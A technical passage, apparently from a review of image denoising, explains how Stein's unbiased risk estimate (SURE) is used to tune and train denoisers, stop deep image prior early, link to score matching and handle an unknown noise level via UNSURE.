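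The survey *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data* (Tachella and Davies, 2026) distinguishes losses that are unbiased only on average over many images from those, like SURE, that are also unbiased for each individual image. SURE can therefore estimate the error of a particular reconstruction after training. Recent work concentrates on noise that is only partly known. *Learning to Recorrupt* (2026), for example, proposes a denoising method that does not assume a noise distribution.

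### Degrees of freedom of unrolled networks

The divergence of a trained denoiser is also informative in itself, as a measure of how closely the output follows the noisy image.

Mardani, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Degrees of Freedom Analysis of Unrolled Neural Networks*, studied networks that alternate a small denoising network with a step that pulls the image back towards the measurements, for a fixed number of rounds. For a simple one-layer denoiser repeated indefinitely, they showed that

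df = n − (average number of active ReLU units)

Each active unit removes one direction from the image. For a finite number of rounds, the formula becomes a sum over all the paths a signal can take through or around the denoising layers. With T rounds, the formula's error is at most (1 + ε)ᵀ − 1 − εT, where ε measures how far the weights of different units are from perpendicular. For four rounds and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.064 degrees of freedom.

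The condition for that bound is very strict. If 1,000 units are active in each round, ε = 0.1 requires the inner product between any two units' weights to be below about 0.000003. The formula is useful for understanding where the degrees of freedom come from, but measuring them with a random probe is safer.

Mardani and colleagues trained networks on between 10 and 230,400 clean image patches, at four noise levels, and evaluated them on 68 other images. SURE, calculated without the clean versions of those images, agreed with the true error. As the training set grew, the degrees of freedom rose and the distance between the output and the noisy image fell, until both levelled off. The networks therefore preserved more of each image. Using the same weights in every round of processing reduced the error when there were fewer than about 1,000 patches and made no difference with more.

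The learning rate was selected from ten values by comparing outputs with the clean test images. Because SURE agreed with the true error, it could probably have been used to select the same rate from the noisy images.

### Choosing a penalty for each image

Conventional denoisers also have hyperparameters, and the best value differs from image to image. Liao, Shen and Xu (2026), in *Oracle Supervision Transfers for Hyperparameter Prediction in Model-Based Image Denoising*, compared ways of choosing the penalty strength λ in total-variation denoising, which smooths an image by penalising absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. They added Gaussian noise to three sets of photographs, drawing a standard deviation from 5 to 50 for each image.

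Their Monte Carlo SURE used the true noise level and compared 15 values of λ, with the same single probe for all 15 on each image. They compared it with HyperDn, a neural network that predicts λ from the noisy image. HyperDn was trained on other images, each paired with the best λ found by searching against its clean version. The same kind of search on the test images gave the best achievable result, called the oracle. The table shows how many decibels each method fell below the oracle and how long it took to choose λ for one image.

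| Test set | Image size | One λ for all images | SURE | HyperDn | SURE time | HyperDn time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBSD68 | 321 × 481 | 1.19 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 2.1 s | 0.014 s |
| Kodak24 | 512 × 768 | 1.58 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 5.7 s | 0.019 s |
| Urban100 | about 1024 × 768 | 1.37 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 11.2 s | 0.047 s |

SURE recovered most of the loss from using a single λ. The remaining gap to the oracle may come partly from SURE's coarse grid, where each value is about 2.5 times the last, while the oracle used a finer search. A second, finer search around the minimum would probably narrow the gap.

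HyperDn was slightly better on every test set and more than 100 times faster, without being given the noise level. However, its training labels came from clean images, and calculating the labels for this denoiser and several others took about 10 days on roughly 600 processor cores. SURE needs no such preparation, so it is attractive for denoising a few images or tuning an unfamiliar denoiser.

The advantage shrinks when the denoiser is slow, because SURE runs it twice per candidate, or 30 times here. Liao and colleagues also tuned a diffusion-based denoiser that takes about 10 seconds per 256 × 256 image, so 30 runs would take about five minutes. Their SURE comparison covers only total-variation denoising with Gaussian noise.

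### Stopping a network fitted to one image

A convolutional network can denoise an image without training data. In *deep image prior*, the network starts from random weights and learns to reproduce a single noisy image. It fits the large structures first and the noise later, so the output partway through training is a denoised image. The main hyperparameter is the number of training steps.

In the original method, the network's input is a fixed array of random numbers. The output depends on the noisy image only through the weights, so if we hold the weights fixed, the divergence is zero and SURE has no penalty term. Metzler and colleagues avoided this by using the noisy image itself as the input. In their example, SURE closely matched the true error during training. They then used SURE as the loss, which removed the need to stop early and gave a lower final error than the best stopping point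 of ordinary training. On a 512 × 512 colour image, this method reached 26.3 decibels in 72 seconds, while a DnCNN trained in advance on other images reached 26.4 in 0.009 seconds. *Deep Image Prior using Stein's Unbiased Risk Estimator* (John, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2021) used generalised SURE to extend the approach to reconstruction from incomplete measurements.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior*, propose holding out pixels instead:

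1. Choose about 2% of the pixels at random and leave them out of the training loss.
2. Train the network on the other 98%.
3. At each step, calculate the squared error between the output and the noisy values at the held-out pixels.
4. Return the output from the step with the lowest held-out error.

If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, the noise at a held-out pixel doesn't affect the weights. The expected held-out error is then the squared distance from the clean pixels plus σ². Since σ² is the same at every step, the rule doesn't require its value. The loss has to omit the held-out pixels, because setting them to zero in the target would train the network to output zero there.

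Huang and colleagues compared this rule with stopping at the lowest SURE value, which they calculated using the true noise level. The table shows their average results for ten natural and ten medical images, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.26 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The gap is measured from the best step of the same training run.

| Images | Stopping rule | Result (decibels) | Gap (decibels) |
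|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | SURE | 21.09 | 1.16 |
| Natural | Held-out pixels | 21.46 | 0.33 |
| Medical | SURE | 17.37 | 3.02 |
| Medical | Held-out pixels | 19.81 | 0.32 |

The held-out rule was much more reliable, although the gap exaggerates its advantage on natural images. The best step of the SURE runs was better on average, perhaps because those runs trained on every pixel, and SURE gave the better final result on five of the ten images. A few bad choices, including one that was 3.71 decibels below the best step, lowered SURE's average.

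Huang and colleagues attribute SURE's unreliability to its high variance on a single training run. Sampling noise seems too small to explain SURE's largest errors. For 65,536 pixels, it typically makes SURE differ from the true error by about 0.6% of σ², while the error of a good reconstruction in these experiments was about 9% of σ². Errors in the divergence are a more likely cause. The weights depend on the noisy image, so calculating the divergence with fixed weights omits part of the penalty, and retraining to calculate it adds the seed noise described earlier.

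One weakness of the held-out rule is that the network fits the noise at the training pixels but not at the held-out ones, so the two groups can reach their lowest error at different steps. The rule also does worse when the noise depends on brightness. With Poisson noise on medical images, its average gap was 2.24 decibels, compared with 4.34 for SURE.

### When a network overfits SURE

SURE is unbiased for a network whose weights don't depend on the images used to calculate it. Training a network to minimise SURE breaks this condition on the training images. The weights are then like millions of hyperparameters chosen to minimise SURE, so the minimum is too low for the reason given in the earlier discussion of excess optimism.

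A flexible enough network can lower SURE without limit. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the network reproduces every training pixel exactly, but its output at each pixel falls by 9 for every unit increase in that pixel's value. The output can do this by zigzagging steeply between the training values. The training error is 0 and the average slope is −9, so the prediction-error version of SURE is 2 · (−9) = −18, although no squared error can be negative. On a second noisy copy of the images, the pixel values would fall elsewhere on the zigzag, and SURE would be large.

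This problem is much smaller in practice, because real networks have limited flexibility and are trained on many images. Still, SURE on the training images is a poor basis for comparing architectures, weight decay or the number of training steps. *Stein's unbiased risk estimate and Hyvärinen's score matching* (Ghosh, Ignatiadis and colleagues, 2026) chooses such hyperparameters by cross-validating SURE. It splits the noisy data into K parts, trains on all but one, and calculates SURE on the part left out. It repeats this for each part and averages the results.

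This still requires held-out images, but they can be noisy. For a large network, one would normally hold out a single set rather than train K times. That set can be small, because 20 images of 65,536 pixels each reduce the sampling noise in SURE to about 0.1% of σ².

### The link to score matching

Training with SURE is equivalent to a method that machine learning developed separately. The *score* of a density is the slope of its logarithm. If s(y) is the score of the noisy data, the denoiser with the lowest possible squared error is

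y + σ²·s(y)

This result, known as Tweedie's formula, means that the best denoiser moves each noisy value towards regions where noisy values are more common. Suppose noisy values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3, and the noise variance is 1. The score is −y/3, so the best denoiser multiplies y by two thirds, the same factor that minimized SURE in the earlier shrinkage example.

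Putting a denoiser of this form into the risk version of SURE gives

σ² + σ⁴ · average of (s² + 2s′)

where s′ is the derivative of the score. The average is the objective of *score matching*, which Aapo Hyvärinen proposed in 2005 for fitting probability models. Minimising SURE over denoisers therefore also estimates the score, the quantity that diffusion models use to generate images.

Ghosh and colleagues apply the equivalence to problems with many noisy estimates, such as the economic mobility of children in each US census tract. The usual approach fits a distribution for the true values by maximum likelihood and derives the denoiser from it. They prove that choosing the distribution by minimizing SURE does nearly as well as knowing the true one, and that the excess error shrinks almost in proportion to 1/n. When the assumed form of the distribution is wrong, SURE often has the lower error,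 because it directly minimizes an estimate of squared error.

### An unknown noise level

The score also shows how much a wrong noise variance costs. If training assumes a variance v instead of σ², the network learns y + v·s(y), which moves each value too far or not far enough. Let r be the lowest possible squared error as a share of σ². With unlimited data and a flexible network, the squared error per pixel becomes

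rσ² + (v − σ²)² · (1 − r)/σ²

For DnCNN on photographs with a noise standard deviation of 25, r is about 0.1. Overstating the standard deviation by 10% sets v to 1.21σ² and raises the error by 40%, or 1.5 decibels, and overstating it by 20% makes the error 2.7 times as large. In the earlier examples, choosing a single penalty worked with much rougher estimates of σ². Denoising is more sensitive because the best achievable error is a small fraction of the noise variance.

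*UNSURE* (Tachella, Davies and Jacques, 2024) removes σ² from the training loss. SURE multiplies the divergence by σ², so when the divergence is zero, the penalty is zero for any σ². *UNSURE* therefore minimises the training error while requiring the divergence to average zero over the data. Blind-spot networks meet a stricter condition, that the derivative of every output pixel with respect to its own input is zero. Under the averaged condition, the output can rise with its own pixel in some places if it falls in others, so the network can still use each pixel's measurement.

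In practice, a number η replaces σ² in the loss, and training adjusts it along with the weights. While the average divergence is positive, η rises and penalises the divergence more heavily, and while it is negative, η falls. Tachella and colleagues prove that the best network under this condition is y + η·s(y), with

η = σ² / (1 − r)

So η is an estimate of the noise variance that is always slightly too high. The resulting error is

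σ² · r / (1 − r)

With r = 0.1, η is 11% above σ² and the error is 0.111σ² instead of 0.1σ², a loss of about 0.5 decibels. In this idealised calculation, SURE is better only if the standard deviation of the noise is known to within about 5%. The loss stays below 1 decibel when r is below about 0.2. This agrees with an experiment in which Tachella and colleagues applied the formula to a pretrained denoiser on high-resolution photographs and lost less than 1 decibel at most noise levels.

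The method fails when the clean data look like noise. If the true values are independent normal numbers with mean zero and variance τ², the distribution of the noisy data depends only on the sum σ² + τ². The method then sets η to that sum, and the network returns zero everywhere. Photographs are rarely close to this case, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

Many cameras also produce noise correlated between neighbouring pixels, for instance after the processing that reconstructs colours. If the covariances are known, SURE can handle this by adding the derivative of each output pixel with respect to its correlated neighbours, weighted by the covariance. If they are unknown, Tachella and colleagues replace the single number η with several, one for each pattern of correlation the noise might contain. Allowing more patterns protects against a wrong noise model but restricts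 the network further, which raises its error.
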